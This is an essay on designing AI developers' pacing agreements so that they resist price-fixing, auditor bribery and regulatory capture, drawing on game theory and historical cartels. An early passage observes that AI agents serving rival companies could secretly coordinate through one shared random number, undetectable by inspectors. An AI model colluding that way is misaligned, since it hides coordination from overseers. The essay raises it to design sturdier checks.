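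Requiring a strong equilibrium, in which no group can gain by deviating together, is often too much to ask. In a single round of the race game, the only equilibrium is for both developers to race. Both would gain by restraining together, so the game has no strong equilibrium. But joint restraint would not last, because it is not itself an equilibrium. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, use a game of this kind to argue that a joint plan its own members would abandon shouldn't count against an equilibrium.

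*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) proposes a definition that excludes such plans. A *coalition-proof equilibrium* only has to withstand a group's plan if that plan is self-enforcing, meaning that no smaller group within the group could gain by breaking away with a self-enforcing plan of its own. An outcome in which both developers race is therefore coalition-proof.

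The same reasoning can protect buyers. In the three-firm market with the safety term, each firm earns about 506. If the firms cut their joint output to the cartel level, each would make 15 units and earn 675. But if two of them kept to 15, the third could make 30 and earn 900. A one-time agreement to cut output is therefore not self-enforcing. (Firms that choose output were among the first applications of the idea, in Bernheim and Whinston (1987), *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II*.)

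Honest reporting under the Clarke tax fails both tests, because the deal between A and B makes both better off and neither gains by breaking it.

The right test depends on whether the participants can enforce a side deal. Bernheim and colleagues assume that people can talk freely but cannot bind themselves. Rivals who can lock deposits into a program can bind themselves, so a designer should hold the rules to the strong standard. If members can also pay each other, even that standard is too weak, because a group will make any deal that raises its total payoff, with the winners compensating the losers.

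Participants can also coordinate in ways that leave little trace. Moreno and Wooders describe a game in which three players each show heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise player 3 wins two pennies and the others lose one each. If everyone tosses a separate coin, all three match a quarter of the time, and players 1 and 2 lose half a penny each on average. If players 1 and 2 secretly share one toss, all three match half the time, and players 1 and 2 break even at player 3's expense.

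AI agents working for two companies could coordinate a side deal with one random number exchanged in advance, and an inspector reading their later messages would find no sign of it. It is safer to design random checks that would still work if all the companies under inspection acted as one.

### Paying an auditor more than a bribe

Jean Tirole brought side deals into the theory of organisations. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), the working paper behind his 1986 article, considers an owner, a supervisor and a worker. In one example, the supervisor is an engineer who inspects a sample of the worker's parts and reports how many are faulty. If the worker cannot bribe the engineer, the owner's best policy is to pay the engineer a flat salary, which gives the engineer no reason to lie.

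Hidden payments reverse this conclusion. The worker will pay the engineer to keep faults out of the report, and an engineer on a flat salary loses nothing by agreeing. In Tirole's example, the owner then learns nothing from the reports and might as well not hire an engineer.

Paying a shared evaluator a flat fee, as advised earlier, removes its interest in members' profits but also makes it cheap to bribe. Adding a reward for reporting a breach remedies this.

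Suppose hiding a breach is worth 60 to a firm. The firm would pay up to 60 to keep it quiet, but bribes lose value on the way. The parties have to disguise the payment, or the auditor receives a favour worth less than it cost. If the auditor ends up with 80% of what the firm spends, the largest bribe is worth 48 to the auditor, so the reward for reporting must be at least 48. In general, the reward R has to satisfy

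R ≥ k·S,

where S is what hiding the breach is worth to those who would pay for silence, and k is the share of a bribe that reaches the auditor.

If three firms pool their stakes, S rises to 180 and the reward must be 144. Pooling only matters when a single report hurts several firms, which can easily happen in a pacing agreement. When A fails a danger test, B and C may have to pass the same test before they train further, so all three would like the failure to stay hidden. If each firm had a separate breach to hide and the auditor earned 48 for reporting each one, the rewards would add up to 144 and pooling would gain the firms nothing.

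A designer can also make bribes less efficient. Tirole expects most hidden payments to be favours instead of cash, so the designer should consider restricting later jobs, consulting work and privileged access to models. If this cuts k from 80% to 40%, the reward for the three-firm case falls from 144 to 72. Tirole also argues that long relationships help supervisors make such deals with the people they supervise, which is another reason to give evaluators fixed terms.

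A firm may pay an auditor to skip an inspection rather than to hide its result. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to cover such bribes and find that the designer can ignore them if supervision is cheap and likely to turn up information.

Suppose an inspection takes effort that the auditor values at 5 and finds an existing breach half the time. The firm would pay the auditor up to 30 to skip it, which is worth 24 to the auditor. A reward of 48 for finding a breach is also worth 24 on average, but the auditor has to make the effort to earn it, so the auditor takes the bribe. Preventing this requires a reward of at least 58. If the inspection finds a breach only one time in ten, the firm would pay only up to 6, worth 4.8 to the auditor, but the reward has to be at least 98. It would be cheaper to let a program choose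 and run the checks, so that an auditor cannot leave one out.

**Invented breaches.** A reward of 48 may tempt an auditor to invent accusations. In Tirole's 1986 model the supervisor can suppress evidence but cannot forge it, and hashed training records come fairly close to meeting that assumption. A separate body should still judge the evidence. If it upholds 2% of invented charges, each earns the auditor 0.96 on average, and a penalty of 1 per rejected charge is enough to deter them. If it upholds half of them, the penalty would have to exceed 48, and an auditor with good evidence might then be afraid to report it.

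The reward need not raise the total cost of auditing. If one audit in ten finds a breach, a reward of 48 averages 4.8 per audit, and whoever pays the auditor can cut the flat fee by that amount. This works if the auditor doesn't mind an uneven income, but a small nonprofit would probably want a higher average payment to make up for it.

### When preventing side deals costs nothing

Tirole's supervisor and worker know the same facts, which makes a side deal easy to arrange. Side deals are harder for rivals, who usually have secrets from each other. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998), a draft of a 2000 *Econometrica* article, studies a government that asks two people how much they value a public good, then sets the amount to provide and the tax each will pay. A go-between can propose that the two send coordinated false reports and compensate each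 other privately. The model assumes that they can enforce the deal but still don't know each other's true values.

The government needs to set the taxes so that the go-between's best option is to propose no side deal. Laffont and Martimort prove that any result the government could reach by tolerating side deals is also available under rules that make them pointless.

Whether these rules do as well as the best rules for people who cannot collude depends on how closely the participants' private information is related. Laffont and Martimort found in 1997 that the rules do equally well when this information is unrelated, because each person in a side deal is tempted to mislead the other and the designer can take advantage of that.

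When two participants' private values for a public good are related, the government can compare their reports and penalise suspicious combinations. If the participants don't collude, this gets honest reports at little cost to the government. But it leaves the participants with so little that they have a strong incentive to agree on a lie. To prevent that, the government has to accept a less efficient amount of the public good in some cases. This loss shrinks when the two values are almost always the same, because the government can cancel the project whenever the reports differ, and honest reports rarely do.

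Rival AI developers probably base their estimates of a danger on similar, but not identical, models and tests. Anyone designing an agreement that checks one developer's estimate against another's should therefore expect the developers to coordinate, and should rely more on evidence that neither can alter.

Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, found a much more general way to prevent losses from collusion. Their example is a buyer who needs one of two suppliers to do a job. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only that supplier knows it. In an ordinary auction where the lower bidder wins and receives the higher bid, the buyer pays 2/3 on average. If the suppliers collude, they can choose who wins and have the other bid 1, so the buyer pays 1.

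In Che and Kim's mechanism, the buyer instead pays exactly 2/3 however the suppliers arrange their bids. The money goes to the losing bidder, who has to pay the winner its bid to do the job. Together, the suppliers keep whatever is left of the 2/3 after the cost of the job, so they want the cheaper supplier to do it. Economists call this "selling the firm" to the group.

| Situation | What it costs the designer to prevent losses from collusion |
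| --- | --- |
| Members' private information is unrelated | Nothing |
| Related information, two members | Some efficiency, as Laffont and Martimort found |
| Related information, three or more members | Usually nothing |
| Only some members collude, and their information is unrelated | Nothing in many standard cases, if the designer can identify two of them |
| Members dislike risk or are short of cash | Something, because the method puts all the risk on them |
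| Members agree in advance whether to take part | The method can fail |

The first four rows assume that members care only about their average payoff. They also assume that everyone knows how likely each cost or value is, which Che and Kim call demanding.

### Fixing what outsiders receive

The buyer in that example is an outsider to the suppliers' deal, so a similar method might protect outsiders in general. Under the safety term in the three-firm market, buyers' surplus exceeds the remaining harm by 1,603, so outsiders are that much better off than they would be without the market. If a government guaranteed outsiders that gain, the firms would pay any shortfall and receive any excess.

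| What the firms do together | Profit before payments | Payment to the firms | Profit after payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt the safety measure and compete | 1,519 | 0 | 1,519 |
| Adopt it and cut output to the cartel level | 2,025 | −1,041 | 984 |
| Skip it and form a cartel | 2,500 | −2,353 | 147 |
| Adopt it and raise output to 80 | 800 | +797 | 1,597 |

Colluding to cut output now costs the firms 535. Their best side deal is to produce more, which leaves outsiders no worse off. The firms gain nothing from a side deal that hurts outsiders, so investigators don't have to find side deals.

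The method is difficult to use because the government would have to measure what the product is worth to buyers and how much harm each unit does. It could probably estimate the first from prices, but people disagree widely about the danger from frontier AI, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. A government that could overcome these problems might as well charge firms for the harm directly and do without an agreement. The method would be more practical if it were used only to protect buyers, where the amounts are smaller, and a separate rule dealt with the danger.

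### When the members write the rules

All these models have a designer outside the group (an owner, a buyer or a government) who wants something other than the members' profit. In Laffont and Martimort's model, a go-between arranges side deals to maximise the members' total gain. Rivals who write a voluntary pact act as their own designer and share the go-between's aim, so they have no reason to choose payments that would make price-fixing unprofitable.

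They also have to cooperate on safety without cooperating on price. Hammond and colleagues treat settings that call for cooperation separately from those meant to be competitive, but a pacing agreement combines the two in one relationship. In the combined game of speed and price, two developers each earn 4 if both restrain only their speed, and 6 if both also keep prices high.

The outcome where the developers restrain only speed can still be coalition-proof. Suppose a commitment device can enforce restraint on speed but not on prices. If the developers set prices once, a deal to raise them is not self-enforcing, because either developer could undercut the other and earn 7 instead of 6. But the outcome is not a strong equilibrium, so any second device that enforces prices will upset it. Repeated dealing can also upset it, as in the earlier pricing game. Coalition-proofness therefore gives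 buyers some protection, but it is narrow and depends mostly on price deals staying hard to enforce.

The members' power to refuse the pact is a bigger problem. Che and Kim point out that if the two suppliers in their model could agree beforehand, both might decline to take part when their costs exceed 2/3. Rivals negotiating a pact necessarily decide together whether to join. If someone offers them rules that make price-fixing unprofitable, they can all refuse and write weaker ones.

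*Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (2006) studies bidders who collude on both whether to take part and what to bid. If at least one bidder stays out of the collusion, or if the colluding bidders form several rival rings, the seller can still do as well as if nobody had colluded.

An outsider broke up coordination in the French mobile phone market. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites research finding that the three established operators had avoided offering low-cost plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. The three then launched cheap brands of their own. A newcomer should have to obey a pacing agreement's safety terms but not join the members' meetings, where they could draw it into a side deal.

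The auditor condition stays the same if someone other than the members pays the reward. If the members pay it, hiding a breach also saves them the reward, so the most they would pay for the auditor's silence rises by the same amount. For three firms the condition becomes R ≥ 0.8 × (180 + R), so the reward has to be at least 720 instead of 144. A member-funded reward of 144 would be too small, because the firms could offer a bribe worth 259 to the auditor.

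The mechanism can also keep rewards for confessing to a side deal. Competition authorities already offer such rewards. Idowu and colleagues describe how the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel, while members that cooperated later got smaller reductions. They suggest similar rules for AI agents, with the largest benefit going to the first agent to report.

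In a safety pact, the reward could come from deposits that members make when they join. If the three firms secretly cut output to the cartel level, each earns 169 more per period than it would by competing, which is worth about 1,690 to a firm with a discount factor of 0.9. If the first firm to confess keeps its own deposit and takes the other two, confessing is more profitable than colluding once each deposit exceeds about 845, or roughly 1.7 periods' profit. The firms cannot profit as a group by staging a confession, because the reward only moves money between them.

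Rivals should not normally profit from accusing each other, but a firm that confesses to a side deal may, because it admits its own part and has to produce evidence. Without the evidence requirement, members could use false confessions to seize a competitor's deposit.

Harmful collusion is hard to tell from useful cooperation, a difficulty Idowu and colleagues call the boundary problem. A reward for reporting any coordination would also give members an incentive to break the safety pact. A fixed menu of approved terms makes the boundary much easier to draw, because the reward can be limited to agreements outside the menu.

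Members also find side deals harder to arrange when they know little about each other's costs and plans. A safety pact that exposes those facts would remove one of the obstacles that collusion-proof rules rely on. This is a reason to limit verification to yes-or-no answers, even where no single leaked fact seems valuable.

Whoever grants the legal protection for a pause is best placed to make the members accept outside payments and forfeitable deposits. In the combined game, each developer gains 2 from restraint on speed alone, so it would accept conditions that lower its payoff by up to 2. A government that refuses protection without those conditions can act as the outside designer that the theory requires. Companies may then try to influence the officials who write the conditions, so outsiders need a way to check those officials too.

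## Publishing the agreement without helping rivals watch each other

Outsiders need to read an agreement to check it and the officials who approved it. But publication can also help a cartel, whose members, as Stigler argued, need to detect each other's secret discounts. The effect of publication depends on which of three things becomes public.

| What could be public | In a pacing agreement | Use to outsiders | Use to members |
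| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Caps, tests, penalties, exit rules | They can object to a harmful term before it starts | Little, since they wrote it |
| Compliance results | Which members kept which terms | They can judge whether the agreement works | Little, since the verifier already tells them |
| Market data | Each member's training computation, release plans, sales and discounts | They can sometimes find a better deal | They can catch a member that competes too hard |

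The published text has to include the numbers. If developers announced only that they had agreed to cap training, newcomer D could not tell that the proportional cap shut it out.

Critics can examine even a short agreement in detail once it is published, and anyone can check their objections against the text. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile blog post, points out that the voluntary accord signed at the White House in September 2026 uses "should" throughout its 308 words and names no auditors, deadlines or penalties. It also objects to a line suggesting that the measures might later become law, because the six signatories would then have written rules that they already meet and smaller rivals don't.

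### Danish concrete prices

Danish concrete firms used to publish list prices but give customers private discounts averaging 25–31%. In October 1993 Denmark's competition authority decided to publish what customers paid, hoping that builders would use the figures to bargain. It collected invoices from 18 plants in three regions for two standard grades of ready-mixed concrete. For each plant it published the list price, the average price paid and the average of the five lowest prices, usually about three months after the sales.

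Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, report that prices of the two grades rose 15–20% within a year, while inflation was 1–2%. In the city of Aarhus, where four plants competed for the same customers, most of the rise came between April and July 1994, just after the authority released its first figures. The plants' prices had differed from their average by up to 30%, but they ended within 2–4% of it, and the largest discounts disappeared.

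Albaek and colleagues conclude that the firms could finally see each other's discounts and so had less reason to give them. They also considered other explanations:

- **Higher demand.** Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994. It was still below its 1991 level.
- **Too little capacity.** In 1987 the industry had produced over 50% more than in 1994 while using about 41% of its production capacity and 62% of its delivery capacity.
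- **Higher costs.** Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement became cheaper.

The study had no figures from regions where the authority published nothing, and the authority refused to share its older prices, so the recovery may explain part of the rise. However, the average value of all concrete sold in Denmark, including grades that the authority did not report, did not rise in the same way. A recovery also wouldn't explain why the Aarhus prices converged. The case is persuasive, although it covers only one small industry. The authority stopped publishing in December 1996.

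The three-month delay did not prevent the harm. The authority sampled the first month of each quarter, so a discount that a plant introduced in February 1994 would have appeared in the April figures, published on 5 July. Rivals would have known about it within five months. In the earlier pricing game, sellers who value next month's profit at 0.9 of this month's can keep prices high even if discounts take up to 10 months to detect. A short delay therefore gives buyers little protection if the data still name each firm.

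The authority also took its figures from real invoices, which the firms would have struggled to do themselves. Albaek and colleagues explain that a trade association could not have relied on its members' reports, because a firm that gives secret discounts has reason to lie about them. A regulator that published verified figures on each AI developer's training would likewise help rivals watch each other.

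### When price disclosure helps buyers

Two studies of American railways, which Albaek and colleagues cite, found that freight rates rose after Congress required disclosure of contract terms. Evidence from shops and petrol stations is more mixed. Chile introduced a public website for petrol prices in stages, and *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2018) used this to compare areas. Margins rose by 9% on average, but rose least, and in some places fell, where drivers searched most for cheap petrol.

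In Germany, petrol and diesel prices settled 1–2% lower after the government made stations report their prices to a public database. Israeli supermarket prices also fell when chains had to post them online. German stations could already read each other's prices from the road, so drivers probably learned more from the database than rivals did. In Denmark the discounts had been secret, so publishing them gave rivals new information.

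Rivals can still use a public database to coordinate. Il Sole 24 Ore's *High petrol prices aren't just down to the war* describes how one Australian chain raises prices at about 15 stations one day before the others, which check the government's website and follow. But keeping information from buyers can also help sellers. *Equilibrium Transition from Loss-Leader Competition* (2025) links restrictions on Chilean pharmacies' advertising to price coordination.

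Information about the whole market has less predictable effects. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) notes that such information can help colluding firms avoid mistaken price wars when a rival cuts its price for an innocent reason. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) models a third party that decides whether to reveal the level of demand. If it keeps demand hidden, colluding firms have to charge one price suited to average demand. If it reveals demand, they can adjust the price, but impatient firms have to charge less than the monopoly price when demand is strong, because undercutting is most profitable then.

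AI developers already publish many of their prices, and an agreement should not stop them from doing so. But it should not collect their private discounts or name the company behind each figure.

### Regimes that required filing

Three older regimes show what happens when the parties to an agreement have to file it.

| Regime | What the parties file | What the public sees | Penalty for not filing |
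| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Webb-Pomerene Act, 1918 | An export association's members, officers and founding contract, with yearly updates | The filings | No antitrust exemption |
| Shipping Act, 1984 | Agreements among ocean carriers, with minutes and monitoring reports for some | The agreements only | No antitrust exemption |
| Article 102 of the UN Charter, 1945 | Treaties | The treaties | No right to rely on the treaty before UN bodies |

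The Webb-Pomerene Act lets American companies form associations to fix export prices if they do not restrain trade within the United States or harm domestic competitors. Researchers have found its public register useful. According to *The Causes and Consequences of Webb-Pomerene Associations*, the economist David Larson classed only 6 of 47 associations as active. Activity was more common in concentrated industries with uniform products, where a cartel is easiest to run.

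Registration did not prevent misconduct. Soda producers registered the Alkali Export Association in 1919, but the Justice Department did not sue it until 1944. In 1949 a court found that it had illegally joined foreign producers in dividing up world markets. The foreign buyers who paid the higher prices had no say under the Act.

Registration has also become rare. Levenstein and Suslow (2005), in *The Changing International Status of Export Cartel Exemptions*, count 39 Webb-Pomerene associations in 1982 and six in 2003. Few companies used a similar exemption that Congress created in 1982, and one suggested reason is that they feared disclosing confidential information. In Germany the number of exempted export cartels fell from 227 in 1972 to 36 in 1999. Most countries require no registration, so nobody can tell whether such cartels are disappearing or going unrecorded. Levenstein and Suslow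 would prefer no exemptions, but argue that an exemption without notice or oversight may be worse than one with both.

**Ocean carriers.** The Shipping Act comes closest to separating an agreement's text from market data. Carriers file their agreements with the Federal Maritime Commission, which invites public comment, and an agreement normally takes effect after 45 days. The commission keeps the minutes and monitoring reports confidential. The Act's weakness is that the commission cannot block an agreement itself and has to persuade a court that the agreement would probably reduce competition and so unreasonably raise costs or cut service. In 2014 the commission let the three largest container lines go ahead with a planned alliance, which China then blocked.

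Until 1999 carriers also had to publish the rates in their contracts with individual customers. Congress made the rates confidential and, at the same time, stopped groups of carriers from forbidding their members to sign separate contracts. The groups soon lost much of their control over prices. Secrecy probably helped customers, as the Danish case suggests, but carriers' new freedom to sign separate contracts could also explain that loss of control.

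**Treaties.** Article 102 of the UN Charter grew out of anger at the secret treaties of the First World War. The League of Nations had declared unregistered treaties not binding. The UN's milder penalty is that parties cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before a UN body. The treaty can still be valid, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in 1994. States that never expect to take a dispute to a UN body therefore lose little by keeping a treaty secret.

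Filing revealed agreements in all three regimes, but it also gave export associations and carriers an antitrust exemption. A pacing agreement should not get antitrust protection until a regulator has considered objections and approved it. The July Senate draft would provide weaker oversight than the Shipping Act because members would need no approval and their notices, unlike those of registered research ventures, would not be public.

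### Hidden terms and security secrets

A published agreement can hide a worse one. The nonaggression pact that Germany and the Soviet Union announced in August 1939 had a secret protocol dividing eastern Europe between them. Several car-shipping lines pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices and rigging bids over more than a decade. They had filed no agreement covering this, so the Shipping Act's antitrust exemption didn't protect them.

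A designer can make side understandings riskier by requiring a senior executive of each member to sign a statement that the filed text is complete. A false statement would be an offence and would end antitrust protection for the whole agreement. The requirement would give an employee who knew about a hidden term something definite to report, though it would not detect the term itself.

Security justifies secrecy more for some parts of an agreement than for others. The questions in a biological weapons test, for example, should stay secret. Nuclear inspection is a useful precedent, because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes its main safeguards agreements with states and its yearly conclusions but keeps the arrangements for particular sites confidential.

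Members could abuse this exception by calling a market term a security secret. Caps, thresholds, membership, fees and exit rules should therefore always be public. If the regulator lets members withhold any other text, the public version should show where the missing text was, how long it was and what it concerned.

Dario Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November 2026, makes a similar distinction. According to a hostile summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), companies would have to disclose serious incidents publicly but could share sensitive material only with evaluators or regulators.

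### Public statements as signals

Rivals can coordinate in public without filing anything. In the class action over the AI slowdown, the plaintiffs call the alleged agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that their complaint contains no internal documents or meeting minutes. The alleged confirmation was a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

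Regulators have dealt with the same problem in pricing. Container lines used to announce price rises weeks ahead, but the announcements told customers little and did not bind the lines. The European Commission worried that the lines were testing whether rivals would follow. In 2016 they promised that future announcements would state the main parts of the total price and appear no more than 31 days before it took effect, and that the announced prices would be maximums. Pearson's *Competition Commission promises hard-hitting action in the cement market* reports that the British authority considered banning price announcements altogether.

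These cases suggest that a statement is more likely to be a signal if it concerns the future, the speaker can withdraw it, and customers cannot use it. Anthropic's June statement about a conditional pause has all three features, though the public also learned something important about the company's position from it.

The November essay is easier to defend. Amodei asked Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. *Noerr* protects such requests to the government. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. Anthropic had already made that decision, but the disclosure let rivals estimate roughly how much time they had gained. Anthropic could have announced the delay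 and its reasons at once and given the length later.

Members of a pacing agreement should be free to explain their own past decisions, warn about dangers and argue for laws. Offers such as "we will slow down if you do" belong in the draft agreement, where outsiders can object.

### A disclosure schedule for one pacing agreement

Suppose A, B and C agree on the cap triggered by a failed danger test, with the earlier thresholds of 60, 80 and 100 units. A regulator keeps a public register and can approve the agreement, which would give it antitrust protection.

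| What the register shows | When | How much detail | Right to object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The draft agreement and the executives' signed statements | 60 days before the start | Full text and every number, except approved security gaps | Anyone; the regulator must answer in writing before deciding |
| Security gaps in the text | With the draft | Subject, length and reason for each | Anyone can ask for an independent, security-cleared reviewer |
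| Changes to the terms | 30 days ahead, or at once if urgent | Old and new wording | Anyone; an urgent change lapses after 60 days unless the regulator confirms it |
| Members' meetings | Within 7 days | Date, people present and topics; minutes go to the regulator | Anyone can ask the regulator to review the minutes |
| Test and compliance results | 1 January and 1 July | Pass or fail for each member and term | Anyone can submit evidence that a result is wrong |
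| Confirmed breaches | Within 14 days of the decision | Member, term, penalty and reasons | The member, or an outsider who thinks the penalty too light |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | What happened and who was harmed; technical warnings go to all developers at once | Anyone affected can add evidence |
| Training totals, research speed, release plans, sales and discounts | Never | None, though the regulator can demand the data | Anyone can ask for a review of prices or market entry |

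Suppose the members file a first draft on 1 March with the proportional cap, and D objects that its limit would be zero. The regulator refuses approval, the members refile with the triggered cap on 1 May, and the agreement starts on 30 June. Without the first draft, D might have learned about the cap only after being shut out.

Suppose developer A's model fails a test on 10 September. The evaluator warns every developer that day without naming A. On 1 January the register shows that A failed, but not how large the model was or how long A paused. Developer B then knows that A probably lost some time, which is still somewhat useful nearly four months later. Hiding the name permanently would protect A's plans better, but it would also keep customers and the public from knowing which developer had the problem. Since the register entry reveals so little commercial detail, the name is worth publishing.

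The 60-day wait is a problem if a danger appears before any agreement is in force. The regulator could let members start an emergency pause at once, with the same 60-day limit as urgent changes, and hold the objection period during the pause.

Paperwork can also favour large companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, complained that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. Under this schedule, the members bear almost all the filing costs. D would publish only its own test results, and only if it trained a model large enough to need a test.

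## Giving outsiders seats and powers

Publishing a pacing agreement lets outsiders object to it, but if they can only comment, they can't make the regulator act on their objections. Regulators sometimes end up serving the companies they oversee, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article about AI pacing, cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which did not approve a single new trunk (long-distance) airline in 40 years.

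Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, suggested adding a third player who can act when the regulator won't. They developed the idea the next year in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Tripartism gives a public-interest group these rights:

- **Information.** The group sees everything the regulator sees.
- **A seat.** It takes part when the regulator and a firm negotiate.
- **Standing.** It can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

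Ayres and Braithwaite use "public interest" loosely. A public interest group must be one that loses if the regulator gives in, but it could be a trade union that polices factory safety, or even a trade association of car-rental firms that wants reliable cars.

### How capture works in the model

Suppose a firm can comply with the purpose of a rule or evade it, and a regulator can enforce the rule flexibly or insist on every detail. The table gives the firm's payoff first and the public's second. The numbers are invented, but they have the ordering that Ayres and Braithwaite assume.

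| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm complies | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm evades | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The regulator and the firm face another prisoner's dilemma. Over many rounds, the regulator can keep a patient firm compliant by being flexible until the firm evades the rules and strict after that.

A captured regulator puts weight a on the firm's payoff and 1 − a on the public's. If the firm evades, the regulator gets 4a from looking away and 2 from punishing the firm, so it looks away once a exceeds 1/2. If the firm complies, the regulator gets 4(1 − a) from needless strictness and 3 from flexibility, so it chooses flexibility once a exceeds 1/4.

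A little sympathy for the firm is therefore useful. A regulator that gives the firm's interests a weight between 1/4 and 1/2 makes no pointless demands but still punishes evasion, which Ayres and Braithwaite call efficient capture. If the weight is above 1/2, the firm evades and earns 4 while the public gets nothing.

Suppose the firm and the regulator were cooperating before the firm began to lobby. Capturing the regulator then raises the firm's payoff from 3 to 4 a period, which is worth 10 to a firm with a discount factor of 0.9. If winning over the regulator costs 4, the firm will do it. If an outside group can also enforce the rule, the firm must win it over too. If that costs another 4, the total is 8 and the firm still gains from capture. A second outside group raises the total to 12, which is more than capture is worth, so the firm won't attempt it.

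In general, N outside groups deter capture if

c(N + 1) > B,

where c is the cost of winning over each body and B is what capture is worth. Three firms that would all gain from a captured regulator can pool their money, as they could to bribe an auditor. They would spend up to 30, so it would take seven groups to deter them.

Seating seven groups would be unwieldy. In the simplest version, Ayres and Braithwaite seat one group and rely on competition for the seat. If a firm wins over the group's leaders, the members can vote them out or another group can ask for the seat. Some activists are also very hard to bribe, and Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that any company would be foolish enough to try it with Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner.

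In the model, the firm has to win over each group separately, so several groups that depend on the same donor should count as one.

### When the third party helps

| Situation | What the third party achieves |
| --- | --- |
| The regulator already punishes evasion | Little, though it makes capture less tempting |
| The regulator is captured, and the group has information and standing | It punishes evasion itself |
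| The group has a seat but no information or power | Nothing |
| The group can sue but can't see what the firm does | It drives the firm to evade |
| The firm has won over every group | Nothing, and the seats make a bad deal look respectable |

Giving a group standing to sue, but no information about whether the firm complies, does damage. Suppose the group thinks the firm complies with probability p. Suing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p) to the group and holding back is worth 3p, so it sues whatever p is. A firm that expects a lawsuit either way gets 0 by complying and 2 by evading, so it evades. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that much of the zeal companies fear in activists comes from shutting them out, because groups that cannot win practical improvements settle for symbolic victories.

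Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as purely theoretical. The evidence they cite is mixed, though weak outsiders were a bigger problem in these studies than zealous ones. A study of 34 US states found that workplace inspections prevented fewer injuries where workers complained more often, but poor inspections may have caused the complaints. In an American scheme that let joint committees of managers and workers inspect their own sites, the committees usually agreed quickly on how to fix a hazard, even when no rule required a fix. When they disagreed, managers could dominate. One worker described a superintendent who announced his decisions without explaining them.

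*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly interest groups influence regulators, and questions whether their proposals would serve the general welfare. This objection is especially strong when a group represents only some of the outsiders.

### Why a safety group should not hold the only seat

In the three-firm market, the best agreement contained only the safety term. Adding a cartel's output limit raised the firms' profit by 506, but buyers lost 1,265. The limit also cut the remaining harm by 225, because the firms made fewer units.

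If only the firms and a group representing accident victims had votes, both would vote for the cartel. The group could do so honestly, because the cartel would make its members safer. A regulator that saw an independent safety group support the deal might reasonably mistake it for a race-ending agreement.

Buyers have the opposite bias. The safety term leaves them 534 worse off, so they would vote against it even though it makes everyone taken together much better off.

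A designer can deal with both problems by matching each group's power to what it stands to lose. A buyers' representative should be able to block market terms but not safety terms. A safety group should be able to challenge a weak safety term or an unpunished breach, but its approval should not be enough to pass a market term.

### The US industry codes of 1933–35

The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let each American industry write a "code of fair competition" and exempted the codes from antitrust law. According to Phenomenal World's *The First New Deal* (2024), the aim was to contain destructive competition and below-cost pricing, which were making the Depression worse. Supporters in effect claimed that the codes would end a race.

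Some terms did protect outsiders. The first code, for cotton textiles, abolished child labour in the mills and set a 40-hour week. It also limited the mills' machines to 80 hours a week, which restricted output.

Trade associations usually drafted the codes. A new agency, the National Recovery Administration, held hearings and took advice from separate boards for industry, labour and consumers. The Labor Advisory Board and the Consumers' Advisory Board could criticise a draft but had no vote, and the agency could ignore them. Once the President approved a code, a "code authority" drawn mostly from the industry ran it. Labour had seats on fewer than one in ten of these authorities, and consumers on hardly any.

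Workers had other powers. The Act guaranteed their right to organise, every code had to include labour standards, and unions could strike. Consumers had no comparable powers. Their board's criticism contributed to a June 1934 policy against price-fixing, but by then codes covered most of American industry.

Studies of individual industries suggest that the codes helped firms to collude:

- **Cement.** Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth (2013), in *Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration*, compared plants between 1929 and 1935. Before the Act, a plant charged more if its nearest neighbour had higher costs, as one would expect of competitors. That link disappeared under the code.
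- **Macaroni.** *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?* (2014) found that the gap between prices and costs did not change. However, prices responded less to costs, varied less between plants and changed less over time, all of which suggest collusion.

A 2002 comparison of manufacturing industries by the economist Jason Taylor also found that the codes reduced output. The macaroni result matters to anyone representing buyers because a board that watched only profit margins would have missed the collusion.

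The codes, some of which restrained price-cutting, also used consumers as enforcers. Firms that complied could display a Blue Eagle emblem, and the government urged people to shop only where they saw it. Consumers could therefore punish firms that broke the codes, but they lacked the information to use this power in their own interest. Taylor and Klein (2008) argue that firms at first overestimated the risk of punishment, including a boycott if they lost the emblem. Compliance collapsed in 1934 as firms' expectations changed, although enforcement policy had not.

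These studies measure the effects of the codes, not the advisory boards, so they cannot show that a stronger consumer board would have prevented collusion. The Supreme Court struck down the codes in May 1935.

### Other ways of seating outsiders

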